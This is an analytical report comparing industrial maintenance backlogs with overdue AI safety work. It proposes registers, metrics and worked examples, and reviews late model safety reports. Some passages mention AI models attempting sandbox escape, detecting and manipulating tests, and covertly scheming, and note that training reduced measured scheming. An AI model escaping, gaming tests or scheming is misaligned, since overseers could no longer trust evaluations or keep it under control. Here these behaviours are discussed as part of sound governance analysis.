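A plant's age could raise both its backlog and its leaks. Across 67 facilities in 2023, age and hours of unfinished repairs were barely related, and the correlation of 0.14 could easily be chance. Among the 23 fixed production platforms, however, the correlation was 0.61. A large backlog on those platforms may partly reflect their age, and a regulator could learn much of the same thing from the year of construction. Still, several older facilities had very few hours outstanding, some because little was happening on them.

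Size is another possible explanation. Facilities with a rising total averaged about 54,000 hours of unfinished repairs, compared with 21,000 for the rest. Larger or more complicated facilities have more equipment that can break and more that can leak. The researchers had data on working hours, which can correct for how busy a facility is but not for how complicated it is.

Which company runs a facility may matter more than either. One operator held 72% of all unfinished repair hours and another held 22%, so comparing facilities with large and small backlogs largely means comparing those two companies with everyone else. The two may run their facilities worse, or they may record repairs more thoroughly and report more incidents. The companies also defined the measure differently, and a 2019 jump in the total partly reflects a change in reporting.

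A fault can also take several years to have consequences, and the delay differs from one kind of incident to another. The researchers could not know how long it was, so if they compared backlogs with incidents too soon, they would have missed a real effect.

National totals for unfinished repairs and serious near misses don't rise and fall together. Unfinished repair hours offshore were 8.5% higher at the end of 2024 than a year earlier, and the highest since records began in 2015. Near misses with the potential for a major accident have stayed at around 30 a year since 2013, with 32 in 2024, according to Havtil's press release. Onshore, unfinished repairs rose by about 11% while such near misses fell from 23 to 6, partly because companies had earlier reported small leaks that did not qualify. In 2025 the onshore indicators were at their lowest recorded level, according to Havtil's *Annual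 Report 2025*. But that year a worker died at the onshore plant at Mongstad and the rig Deepsea Bollsta had a serious well control incident, and both events could have been much worse.

Earlier Norwegian work is similarly divided. The consultancy Proactima concluded in 2023 that published research and accident investigations showed a clear connection between maintenance and accidents. It also found that companies mostly did not see this connection in their own operations and had few routines for looking for it. DNV, another consultancy, had found a weaker connection in 2022.

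Norway's RNNP comes fairly close to testing whether a Tier 4 indicator foreshadows Tier 1 and 2 releases. API's annual survey can't provide a similar test for US refineries because it leaves out Tier 4. Based on the Norwegian evidence, a large or growing repair backlog is probably a mild warning sign. That evidence is too limited to show how mild, or to support any conclusion about overdue counts in particular.

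### Backlogs in the UK

The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) inspected offshore installations between 2004 and 2007 under a programme called KP3. Two deaths from equipment failures in 2002 helped prompt the programme (Drilling Contractor, *3-year study concludes industry needs stronger focus on asset integrity*). Teams of three inspectors rated each installation's safety-critical equipment, and how the operator managed it, as red, amber or green (HSE, *Analysis of inspection reports from Asset Integrity Key Programme 3*). They judged the plant to be in poor physical condition at more than half the sites, and found backlogs of 26,000 hours of non-routine maintenance (SHP, *Asset integrity remains a challenge for offshore industry*, 2009).

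If backlogs lead to leaks, releases should have fallen once operators started to address them. Oil & Gas IQ's *Asset integrity management in today's UK industry* reports that releases didn't improve from 2006 to 2008, but major and significant ones fell by 17.5% in 2008/09. This is weak support, because a one-year fall could be luck and the whole industry had been under the same scrutiny, so there was no comparison group.

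The improvement in maintenance did not last. Average safety-critical backlog per installation rose from about 1,950 hours in 2009 to 8,900 in 2014. Deferred work grew fastest, from 700 hours to nearly 4,000. By December 2022 the Magnus platform had a backlog of 17,800 hours, including about 10,000 hours of deferred work on electrical equipment designed not to ignite gas, according to The Press and Journal's *HSE documents lay bare alarming safety failings in North Sea*. An HSE official, quoted by Energy Voice, said that poor maintenance management "can be a very strong indicator" of wider failures in a company's safety management. Her view deserves some weight because inspectors visit many platforms, but it is a professional judgement that the hours alone can't confirm. Testing it would require following platforms with large and small backlogs for several years and comparing their releases.

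### Maintenance can cause leaks

Any test of whether maintenance backlogs predict accidents has to account for the leaks people cause while doing maintenance. *Root causes of hydrocarbon leaks on offshore petroleum installations* covers all 78 leaks above 0.1 kilograms per second from process equipment on the Norwegian shelf between 2008 and 2014. About 60% happened while people were working on normally pressurized systems, most often doing preventive maintenance. Many began during the preparations, before the maintenance started. *Maintenance of petroleum process plant systems as a source of major accidents?* reports that testing and recertifying safety valves alone causes about one leak a year. It adds that work on such a valve began the chain of events that destroyed the Piper Alpha platform in 1988.

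Maintenance on an offshore platform can itself cause leaks, and this can distort the statistics in both directions. A platform that skips maintenance may have fewer leaks for a year or two, which makes its backlog look harmless. A platform that rushes to clear its backlog may have more leaks, and a researcher may blame the backlog for leaks caused by the rush. For the same reason, a manager shouldn't respond to a high count of overdue jobs by ordering the crew to finish everything by the end of the month.

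### A worked example

Suppose the link were strong and well measured. The following numbers are invented. One plant in 1,000 has a major accident each year. Of the plants that are about to have one, 80% have a large backlog of safety work. Of the other plants, 30% do. The chance of an accident at a plant with a large backlog is then

$$P(\text{accident} \mid \text{backlog}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.001}{0.8 \times 0.001 + 0.3 \times 0.999} \approx 0.0027$$

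or about 2.7 in 1,000. The same numbers are easier to follow as a count of 100,000 plants watched for one year.

| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large backlog | 80 | 29,970 | 30,050 |
| No large backlog | 20 | 69,930 | 69,950 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Most accidents in the table happen at plants with large backlogs, but 99.7% of the plants with large backlogs have no accident during the year. An investigator who visits only the 100 plants with accidents finds a large backlog at 80 of them and may conclude that backlogs are an excellent warning. Case histories can give a rough idea of the 80%, but not of the 30%, because nobody investigates the accident-free plants it comes from.

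The 30% rate of large backlogs among other plants limits the value of the signal more than the 80% rate among plants heading for an accident. Even if every plant heading for an accident had a large backlog, the risk at a plant with one would be only 3.3 in 1,000. For the risk to reach one in ten with the 80% unchanged, fewer than 1% of the other plants could have large backlogs. Real backlogs are much more common than that. In the Norwegian study, 40% of the facilities with enough data had a rising total of unfinished repairs, and using 40% instead of 30% in the formula lowers the risk to 2 in 1,000.

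A signal this weak can still help a regulator decide where to send its inspectors, because an inspection may be worth its cost only at plants with large backlogs. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a major accident costs $1 billion and that a thorough inspection costs $150,000 and prevents one in ten of the accidents that would otherwise happen. At a plant with a large backlog, the inspection saves an average of about $270,000, so it is worth doing. At a plant without one, where the risk is about 0.3 in 1,000, it saves about $29,000, which is less than it costs.

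Suppose the regulator treats the backlog as a prediction and closes the plant for a year, at a cost of $100 million. Even if closure removes the risk entirely, it saves only $2.7 million on average. The regulator would have to close about 375 plants to prevent one accident. An inspector who finds a pipe worn almost through has much better grounds for closing the plant, because the risk from that pipe is far higher than 2.7 in 1,000.

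The calculation works just as well if poor management causes both the backlog and the accidents. In that case, though, hiring contractors to clear the old actions would reduce the backlog without making the plant much safer, and the plant would no longer stand out for inspection in the next year's count.

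## What could an AI developer count, and how would the numbers be calculated?

To build a count like a refinery's, an AI developer would need a list of safety actions, each with an owner and a due date. Some of the material for such a list is already public. Twelve developers had published safety frameworks by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. These frameworks are policies on the tests and safeguards a model needs at each level of capability, and they mostly concern severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. They contain some dates, some owners and a lot of vague wording.

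Three kinds of work at an AI developer can run late much as work at a plant does. The first is pre-deployment evaluation, which tests a model for dangerous capabilities or behaviour and which the developer should finish before anyone uses the model. The second is fixing red-team findings, which are weaknesses found by people or programs the developer has asked to attack a model or its protections. The third is installing safeguards, which limit what a model can do or who can misuse or steal it.

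The table matches each kind to its plant equivalent. Where the frameworks give no date or owner, the entry is a suggestion.

| | Evaluation | Red-team finding | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant equivalent | Vessel inspection | Inspector's repair recommendation | Relief valve or shutdown system |
| Clock starts when | The developer picks a model version for use or release | The finder reports the weakness | A test shows the model has reached a capability level |
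| Due date | First use outside the test environment | A date fixed by severity, or the next widening of access if sooner | Release, or immediately at the most dangerous levels |
| Owner | The manager in charge of the launch | The engineer who maintains the weak component | A named executive who can stop the launch |
| Evidence for closure | Results for the version in use, reviewed by someone who did not run the tests | The attack and variations on it fail in someone else's hands | Measured performance above a threshold set in advance |

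### Evaluations

An evaluation is the equivalent of a vessel inspection, and the developer can close it even if the result is bad. If tests show that a model could help a novice make a weapon, the developer closes the evaluation and opens new actions to deal with the danger.

A safety evaluation is naturally due when people start using the model, and developers use models themselves before selling them. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has three stages: research in isolated environments, practical use by employees, and release to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model needs a safety review to move from one stage to the next. Each model therefore has two due dates, one for staff use and one for release. A developer that counted only releases would not record an evaluation as overdue if it finished a month after employees started using the model but before release.

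Some evaluations take a fairly predictable time. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, reports in *Frontier Capability Assessments* that automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Testing whether a model removes an obstacle to serious harm, such as a novice's lack of laboratory skill, takes between a few days and a couple of weeks for models near a worrying level, and longer if the results need investigating. Simulations of a whole attack, with human participants, cost so much that they may not be feasible for every model. If a developer picks a version on 1 June and plans to release it on 5 June, an evaluation will probably finish late, and a manager can see this before anything is overdue.

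The launch manager should own the action because the launch date usually determines whether the evaluation is late. If the evaluation team owned it, a manager could give the team four days for two weeks' work, and the overdue item would appear under the team's name. The testers should still be separate from the people who built the model, which is how most leading developers do it.

Some developers release a model to a few trusted partners or limit how much each person can use it while testing continues. The Frontier Model Forum describes this as an option when early tests indicate minimal risk. This resembles a plant's approved deferral, and a developer could count it as one if, before the release, someone with the authority to accept the risk signs a record of the limits and the evaluation's new due date. Without that record, the evaluation counts as overdue.

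Models also need evaluating again, as vessels do. The published rules differ on when.

| Policy or law | When the developer must look again |
|---|---|
| Microsoft | At least every six months, with an initial assessment that may lead to deeper tests |
| Naver (South Korea) | Every three months, or sooner if performance has risen sixfold |
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | After a fourfold rise in "effective compute", or six months' worth of improvements made after training |
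| Google DeepMind | When a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better |
| EU Code of Practice | At least every six months, with an updated report on its most capable models on the market |
| California's SB 53 | Every three months, with a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets |

Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better algorithms. Among the rules METR compiled, those with calendar dates are by far the easiest to count. Under Google DeepMind's rule, nothing is due until someone judges a change to be material, so the overdue count depends on that person's judgement.

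The calendar date also usually determines when an action is due if a rule has both a date and a performance trigger. A fourfold rise within six months is equivalent to sixteenfold growth a year, and a sixfold rise within three months to almost 1,300-fold growth a year. A developer whose models improved steadily but more slowly than this would always reach the calendar date first. The performance triggers matter mostly for sudden jumps, such as those from a new model.

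To close an evaluation, the developer should have results for the version people are using, or an argument for why an earlier version's results still apply. If the testers write down their questions, scoring and planned analysis beforehand, a reviewer can see which tests they dropped. The Frontier Model Forum warns that planning this way can be undesirable, since testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. The testers could keep the original plan and record each change with a reason.

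### Red-team findings

A red-team finding corresponds to the inspector's recommendation to weld a corroding vessel. The developer should measure a finding's age from when the finder reports the weakness, because measuring from when an engineer confirms it could leave out weeks spent waiting in a queue.

The frameworks contain nothing like a standard repair time. METR lists nine elements that recur in them, including the timing of evaluations, and none is a time limit for fixing a known weakness. A developer could set its own limits, for example 7 days for a weakness that defeats a required safeguard in a model already in use, 30 days for other serious weaknesses and 90 days for the rest. These numbers are arbitrary, but a developer that sets them in advance can't choose a convenient date after seeing how hard the repair is. For the worst findings, it should also restrict access at once, as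 a plant might lower the pressure in a vessel awaiting a weld.

Developers also have to decide what counts as one finding. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continuously trying to escape from its isolated training environments. Automated attackers like these could report the same gap a hundred times in slightly different words. If a developer counted each successful attack instead of each underlying cause, it would record a hundred actions instead of one, even though a single repair would close them all.

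Someone other than the owner should check the repair. The check should include variations on the attack, because an engineer can block one exact wording and leave the weakness in place. Repeating only the original attack would be a little like the alarm test at Texas City, which couldn't reveal the damaged float.

Models respond somewhat randomly, so one failed attack proves little. If 300 independent attempts all fail, a tester can be about 95% confident that the true success rate is below 1%. The calculation applies only to attacks like those tested, and a determined attacker will look for others.

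### Safeguards

A safeguard's due date is usually set by an event, just as a plant must have a relief valve before it runs the equipment. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra was the first to reach the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards. An announcement like this gives a clear date to start counting from.

Under OpenAI's framework, safeguards for the High level must be in place before release, and safeguards for the higher Critical level must also protect the model during development. If a developer discovers a Critical capability halfway through development, the safeguards are therefore due immediately. They will be overdue unless the developer built them beforehand or stops work on the model until they are ready.

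*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) uses a pair of measures that could define precisely when a safety action opens and closes. A key risk indicator measures a proxy for the level of risk, and a key control indicator measures a proxy for how well the protections work. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must reach a matching one. In a hypothetical example, if novices using the model complete more than 40% of the steps in a simulated laboratory task, the program that screens users' requests must block 99% of a fixed set of harmful ones. The safety action opens when the novices' result passes 40% and closes when tests show the program blocking 99%. If the program takes three months to build, the developer should start work at a lower reading, say 25%, because waiting for 40% would mean three months of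 delay or exposure.

Most frameworks are a long way from this. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best scored 34% and the median was 18%. Developers often wrote that they "may consider" an action or would take it "as appropriate". This wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether developers kept their commitments, and an action promised only "as appropriate" can't become overdue. The scores measure what companies wrote, not what they do, so a developer with a good internal list could still score poorly.

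The kind of promise a developer makes also affects the count, as Anthropic's policies show. Its first policy committed it to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under that rule, a missing safeguard is overdue as soon as a model reaches that level. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company defer safeguards it could not implement immediately, with no end date, provided it acted promptly to reduce the interim risk to acceptable levels. The current version (2026) sets out the company's plans in a public roadmap whose goals are "not hard commitments", although the company promises to grade its own progress openly. A register can still include such goals if they have dates, but it should mark them as goals, because missing one is different from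 breaking a rule.

The evidence for closing a safety action should describe the resulting protection rather than the work done. In April 2026 Anthropic recorded that it had met its goal of launching a set of ambitious security research projects, and replaced that goal with more detailed ones for the projects. Anyone can check whether a project has started, but starting it doesn't yet protect a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers how the company will confirm internally, and show outsiders, that its safeguards are sufficient. An action to add a safeguard should stay open until such confirmation exists. The framework may change, since OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

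Finding an owner for each action may be the hardest part. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, analysed a generic AI developer reconstructed from public documents. They found four important jobs with no named person or team: maintaining access policies, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents. They also found a named role that could let a model run temporarily before its audit, but none that could narrow its use. Companies may have assigned these jobs privately. If they haven't, nobody is responsible when the work is late, so a register should count actions without an owner separately.

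### The hazard log

Dangerous industries keep a hazard log, a running list of the ways a system could cause harm and what the organisation is doing about each. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that a tracking system linked to the log can assign actions for every hazard that is not yet acceptable. They think AI developers are in some ways well placed to keep such a log because developers already publish evaluations and system cards, which are reports on a model's risks and safeguards. That seems a little generous, because a system card describes a model around the time of its release, while a log has to show what is still unfinished afterwards.

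The log lists hazards, and the register lists the actions meant to address them. A hazard might be "a user tricks the model into explaining how to make a nerve agent". The related actions could be to measure the model's knowledge of nerve agents, block a particular trick and install a screening program. The developer can close all three while the hazard stays in the log, because somebody may find another trick.

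Each action in the register needs at least its first due date, its current due date, a severity, an owner, the model version, the evidence for closure and the name of whoever approved any deferral. A developer that overwrites the first due date can't calculate several of the figures below.

Some safety work has no due date unless the developer sets one. Carlucci and colleagues suggest tracking the number and age of exceptions to a developer's rules on permissions and isolation, for example when a team gets permission to let a model reach an outside website. These exceptions resemble a plant's temporary changes to equipment. If every exception expires after 30 days, one still in force on day 31 can be counted like any other overdue action.

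Carlucci and colleagues also propose measures that don't involve due dates, such as the share of AI activity that a developer monitors, the time it takes someone to intervene after an alert, and the amount of AI-written code compared with what human reviewers can check. A developer could have no overdue actions and still take two hours to respond to an alert about a program that finishes its work in ten minutes. The researchers had no operational data, so they could not confirm that any real developer has these problems.

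### One quarter's register

Suppose a developer has 40 safety actions with first due dates between April and June, and no other open actions. On 30 June the register shows 30 closed on time, 4 deferred to later dates and 6 overdue. An independent checker then examines the evidence for all 30 closures and finds that 3 are false, perhaps because the repair worked only on an older version of the model.

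| Measure | What it divides | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closure rate, first due dates | Closed on time by all actions first due in the quarter | 30 ÷ 40 | 75% |
| Closure rate, current due dates | Closed on time by actions still due in the quarter after deferrals | 30 ÷ 36 | 83% |
| Verified closure rate | Closures that passed the check by all actions first due | 27 ÷ 40 | 67.5% |
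| Deferral rate | Deferred by all actions first due | 4 ÷ 40 | 10% |
| Original-date overdue rate | Still open after the first due date by all actions first due | 10 ÷ 40 | 25% |
| Overdue share of open items | Overdue by all open actions | 6 ÷ 10 | 60% |

The closure rate is 75% or 83%, depending on how the developer treats four actions. Either figure is correct, but the developer should publish its formula with the number and use the same one every quarter. The simplest choice is to use first due dates and report the deferral rate alongside, so that a reader can calculate the other version. After the check, the overdue rate based on first due dates also rises, from 25% to 32.5%, because the three actions wrongly recorded as closed are still open.

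Checking every closure may cost too much. A checker can examine a random sample and estimate the rate:

$$\text{verified closure rate} \approx \frac{\text{closed on time}}{\text{first due in the period}} \times \frac{\text{checked closures that passed}}{\text{closures checked}}$$

If the checker picks 10 of the 30 closures and finds that one of them is false, the estimate is 75% × 90%, or 67.5%. But small samples are unreliable. If three of the 30 closures are false, a random sample of ten will include none of them 28% of the time, and the estimate will stay at 75%.

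Now suppose a developer has 10 open actions, 6 of them overdue, and a red team reports 40 new findings on 1 July, none due before August. The overdue share drops overnight from 60% to 12%, even though nobody has fixed anything and the developer knows of more weaknesses than it did the day before. The percentage alone doesn't show whether the share fell because red-teaming increased or because engineers are finishing repairs, so the register should always show the number of overdue actions and the total number of open actions beside it.

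In the Norwegian offshore data, facilities with large or growing totals of unfinished repairs had more incidents, which is a reason to report the total backlog. But at an AI developer, the jump from 10 to 50 may come from a better red team, and a manager who treated it as a failure would discourage people from looking for problems. Reporting new findings separately from old ones partly avoids this. By the end of September, people will know how many of the 40 new findings the developer closed.

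#### Days overdue

Counting the days each action is overdue shows whether delays are short or long. Suppose the six overdue actions are 2, 4, 6, 10, 14 and 84 days late. The mean is 20 days and the median is 8, but neither shows that one action has been overdue for almost the whole quarter. The register should also give the longest delay.

The mean can also rise when the amount of late work falls. If engineers finish the three least overdue actions that day, the mean for the remaining three rises to 36 days. The total number of days overdue doesn't have this problem, since it falls from 120 to 108.

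Deferred actions have no overdue days when counted from their current due dates. If the four deferred actions are 10, 20, 30 and 60 days past their first due dates, they add 120 days, as many as the six overdue actions. A developer that counts only from current due dates would leave out half of the total delay.

Evaluations and safeguards need one more measure, because what matters most is how long people used a model without them:

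$$\text{unprotected share} = \frac{\text{days in use without a required evaluation or safeguard}}{\text{days in use}}$$

If employees use a model for 60 days and the evaluation finishes on day 15, the share of that time without a finished evaluation is 25%. Approving a deferral doesn't change the result, as with CCPS's measure of the time a plant runs with failed safety equipment. The measure covers only what the developer lists as required.

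#### Severity

Because a plain count treats critical and minor actions alike, a developer can multiply each action by a weight for severity before adding them up:

$$\text{weighted closure rate} = \frac{\text{sum of weights of actions closed on time}}{\text{sum of weights of actions first due}}$$

Suppose the 40 actions divide as follows.

| Severity | Weight | Due | Closed on time | Deferred | Overdue |
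|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 10 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Serious | 3 | 12 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Minor | 1 | 24 | 22 | 0 | 2 |
| All actions | | 40 | 30 | 4 | 6 |
| Weighted total | | 100 | 53 | 26 | 21 |

Weighting lowers the closure rate from 75% to 53% because the developer finished nearly all the minor work but only one of the four critical actions. It raises the deferral rate from 10% to 26%. If the three false closures are the one closed critical action and two minor ones, the weighted verified closure rate is 41%.

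These results depend heavily on the weights. The closure rate would be 62.5% with weights of 4, 2 and 1, and 35% with weights of 100, 10 and 1. No set of weights is correct. Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but Feakins and colleagues point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe appears infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would outweigh everything else in the sum. The weighted rate is useful for comparing quarters if the weights stay fixed. Critical actions are better listed individually, since there are only four and a manager can read them.

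### Where the analogy fails

A plant sets its inspection dates for physical reasons. Suppose a vessel wall is 3 millimetres thicker than it needs to be and loses a quarter of a millimetre a year. It will reach its limit in 12 years, so an inspector who comes back after six should have plenty of time to act. If the next measurement shows faster corrosion, she can shorten the interval. She can also explain why an inspection that is a month late on such a vessel probably matters little.

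Developers have no comparable rate for judging when an evaluation has gone stale. Anthropic said its old six-month rule used calendar time because it did not yet have a metric that could estimate the effect of the improvements more precisely. The closest candidate is perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's leaders have proposed using it, together with other evaluations, as a basis for shared limits on capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI's published figures also come from its internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

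The corrosion calculation requires knowing how thick a wall must be to hold a given pressure. Developers couldn't do the same calculation even with a perfect measure of perplexity, because nobody knows the perplexity at which a model becomes able to help build a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum says developers can't yet reliably predict how gains on particular benchmarks will translate into real-world abilities. An evaluation can also become outdated while the model stays the same, because attackers may find better tools or methods for using it. For this reason, OpenAI's framework treats the result of any one round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do.

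A count of overdue evaluations can show whether a developer kept to its own schedule, but not whether the schedule was sensible. A developer that tests every twelve months and is never late may be in more danger than one that tests every month and is often a week late.

Models also change within weeks, while a vessel may stay in service for decades. Carlucci and colleagues describe how a company could swap in a new model whose behaviour differs overnight, while the monitoring is still set up for the old one. Every closure that rested on tests of the old model is then in doubt, even though nothing in the register has changed. A developer could reopen critical findings and retest them on each new model. It would have to count the reopened actions separately, or a quarter with two new models would look like a collapse in safety work. Cancelling findings about a retired model is reasonable only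 if somebody has checked the replacement for the same weaknesses.

The rules also change quickly. Anthropic issued five versions of its current policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Some changes were minor, but if a new version removes a requirement, any overdue action attached to it disappears from the count. AI developers have no equivalent of a plant's inspection code. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) that most AI risk standards predate today's general-purpose models and that there is no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these models' risks.

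A model may also behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested, whereas a steel wall has the same thickness whether or not anyone is measuring it. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic says it can't guarantee that it will keep meeting its standard for preventing sabotage, partly because AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. An engineer who retests a model and sees good behaviour therefore has weaker evidence for closing a finding than a welder has from a second thickness reading.

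Finally, some weaknesses can be reduced but not eliminated. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests, for example, makes refusals more likely but not certain. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research that cut the measured rate of scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of its own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. An action to bring the measured rate below 1% is now closed, but an action to stop the model from scheming is still open and may stay open for ever.

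Setting a measurable target is the more practical choice, but the register must then also record the remaining risk. In safety engineering, a "risk owner" decides whether to accept that risk or reduce it further. A developer could record each acceptance with the owner's name, the measured rate, the model version and a date for reviewing the decision. A late review would count as overdue. The developer should also report acceptances separately from repairs in the closure figures. If 5 of the 30 closures in the example register were acceptances, the closure rate would still be 75%, but at most 25 of the 40 actions, or 62.5%, would have ended with the work done.

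## How often are safety evaluations of AI models late?

Nobody outside the AI developers knows how often their safety evaluations are late. Calculating a rate would require a developer's full schedule of evaluations, with the date each was due and the date it finished, and no developer publishes one. The public record consists of release dates, report dates, a few company admissions and some press stories. Most of the known cases became public because a journalist or campaigner noticed that a document was missing.

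Most of this evidence concerns reports rather than the evaluations themselves. Developers usually publish a system card, which some call a model card, with a new model. A developer must finish a test before describing its results, so the test ended no later than the card's date. The tests were probably done in time if the card comes out with the model, but if it comes out three weeks later, the developer may have finished them before the release or during those three weeks.

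### Anthropic's three days

Anthropic has made the most precise admission of a late evaluation. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, quoted in the LessWrong post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, required an evaluation after every fourfold rise in effective compute and every three months to catch improvements made after training. In October 2024, Anthropic reported in a review of its first year under the policy that it had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month interval.

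Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) says that teams used the three-day delay to improve the tests and that the risk was minimal. The company also lengthened the interval between evaluations to six months, because the three-month rule had pushed teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. Under the new interval, the same evaluations would have been almost three months early. The change is reasonable if the quarterly tests were rushed, but a reader comparing lateness before and after October 2024 would see an improvement even if the teams worked at the same speed.

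The new policy may also have changed the deadline from a date for finishing the evaluations to a date for starting them. A commenter on the LessWrong post read it this way, and pointed out that the old rule's deadline for finishing was awkward when nobody knows how long the evaluations will take. On that reading, an evaluation that starts on time would not be late even if it took two months.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1

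Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and Kavukcuoglu (2025), in *Gemini 2.5*, called it the company's most intelligent model. Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) came out 22 days later, on 16 April. A fuller report followed in late June, about three months after the release.

Whether the card was late depends on what Google had promised. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) lists three commitments. At the White House in July 2023, Google agreed to publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the state of the art. Later that year it accepted a G7 code with a similar duty, and in Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about its risk assessments. None of the quoted passages contains a deadline, though most people would take a promise to report on a release to mean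 a report at the time of release.

On 2 April Google told the reporters that it had tested the model before release and that a model card was "forthcoming". According to *Experts say Gemini 2.5 safety report is too thin* (Gülen, 2025), Google publishes technical reports only for models it considers past the experimental stage. By that standard no report was due in March, although the public was already using the model. Google also said it would publish its fuller safety report once per model family. Fortune reported that AI governance expert Kevin Bankston worried this would leave versions later adapted for coding or cybersecurity without evaluation results of their own.

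In August 2025, 60 British lawmakers signed a letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. They asked Google to define deployment as the moment the public can use a model and to publish its safety reports on a set timeline (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). With both changes, anyone could tell whether a report was overdue. Google replied that it was already fulfilling its commitments.

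OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 without a system card and said it did not plan to publish one because the model was "not a frontier model", according to a TechCrunch report carried by AllSides (2025). OpenAI argued that its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. A report that a developer has decided not to write can't become overdue, just as the pipe repairs that Chevron's managers refused couldn't. To make such decisions visible, a developer would have to list the releases it had exempted and give the reason for each.

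OpenAI published a system card for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after releasing the tool. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*).

### Reports published in 2026

xAI opened Grok 4.20 to outside developers on 10 March 2026, according to AI CERTS's *AI Safety Lessons from xAI Grok 4.20 Factuality Push*. The date on xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) is 7 April, 28 days later. The release date comes from a blog post, and xAI may have published an earlier version of the card, so the gap is uncertain.

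The next model in the series to attract a complaint was Grok 4.5, released on 9 July under the company's new name, SpaceXAI. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, reported that it had no model card. A card does exist, so at worst it was late, by an unknown number of days. But SpaceXAI says the card is mainly meant to describe the model's capabilities, to show where it is most useful, so it may not be much of a safety report.

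The date on a safety report may not be the date it was first published. Fortune (2026) covered the release of Meta's Muse Spark on 8 April. The same day, Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) listed a safety report on the model among the work Meta was presenting. But Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is dated 28 April. Either Meta published the full report 20 days after the model, or it published the report at launch and later replaced it with a revised copy. An outsider who didn't save a copy on release day can't tell which happened.

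Three months later, Meta published a safety evaluation on time. Its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) is dated 9 July, the day Fortune (2026) reported the model's release. The evaluators found that the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold before safeguards, and the company said its safeguards had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower.

On 10 February, five days after releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. It had promised to write such reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, but had not said when. The published report was the "external-facing version", so the internal version may have been ready before the release.

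| Item | Due or released | Finished or published | Gap | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 evaluations | Three months after the previous round | Three days later | 3 days | None about the dates |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, model card | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days | Whether an experimental release needed a card |
| GPT-4.1, system card | 14 April 2025 | None planned | No end date | Whether OpenAI owed a card |
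| Claude Opus 4.6, sabotage report | 5 February 2026 | 10 February 2026 | 5 days | Anthropic set no deadline |
| Grok 4.20, system card | 10 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 28 days | Release date from a blog post |
| Muse Spark, safety report | 8 April 2026 | Dated 28 April 2026 | 0 or 20 days | Meta may have revised an earlier copy |
| Muse Spark 1.1, evaluation report | 9 July 2026 | 9 July 2026 | 0 days | None about the dates |

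Six of the seven rows are model releases. If every report was due on release day, and the date on the Muse Spark report is the date it first appeared, five of the six (83%) were late or missing. If each developer's own account of what it owed is correct, at most one (17%), Grok 4.20, was late. Neither figure is a reliable estimate for the industry, because these six releases are not a random sample. Reporters write about missing cards far more often than about punctual ones, and the table leaves out dozens of releases that nobody complained about.

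### Shorter testing periods

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut its safety testing from months to days. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the story to eight people familiar with the matter, who also described the tests as less thorough. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. One current tester called this reckless. OpenAI disputed the account and said its safety practices were still rigorous.

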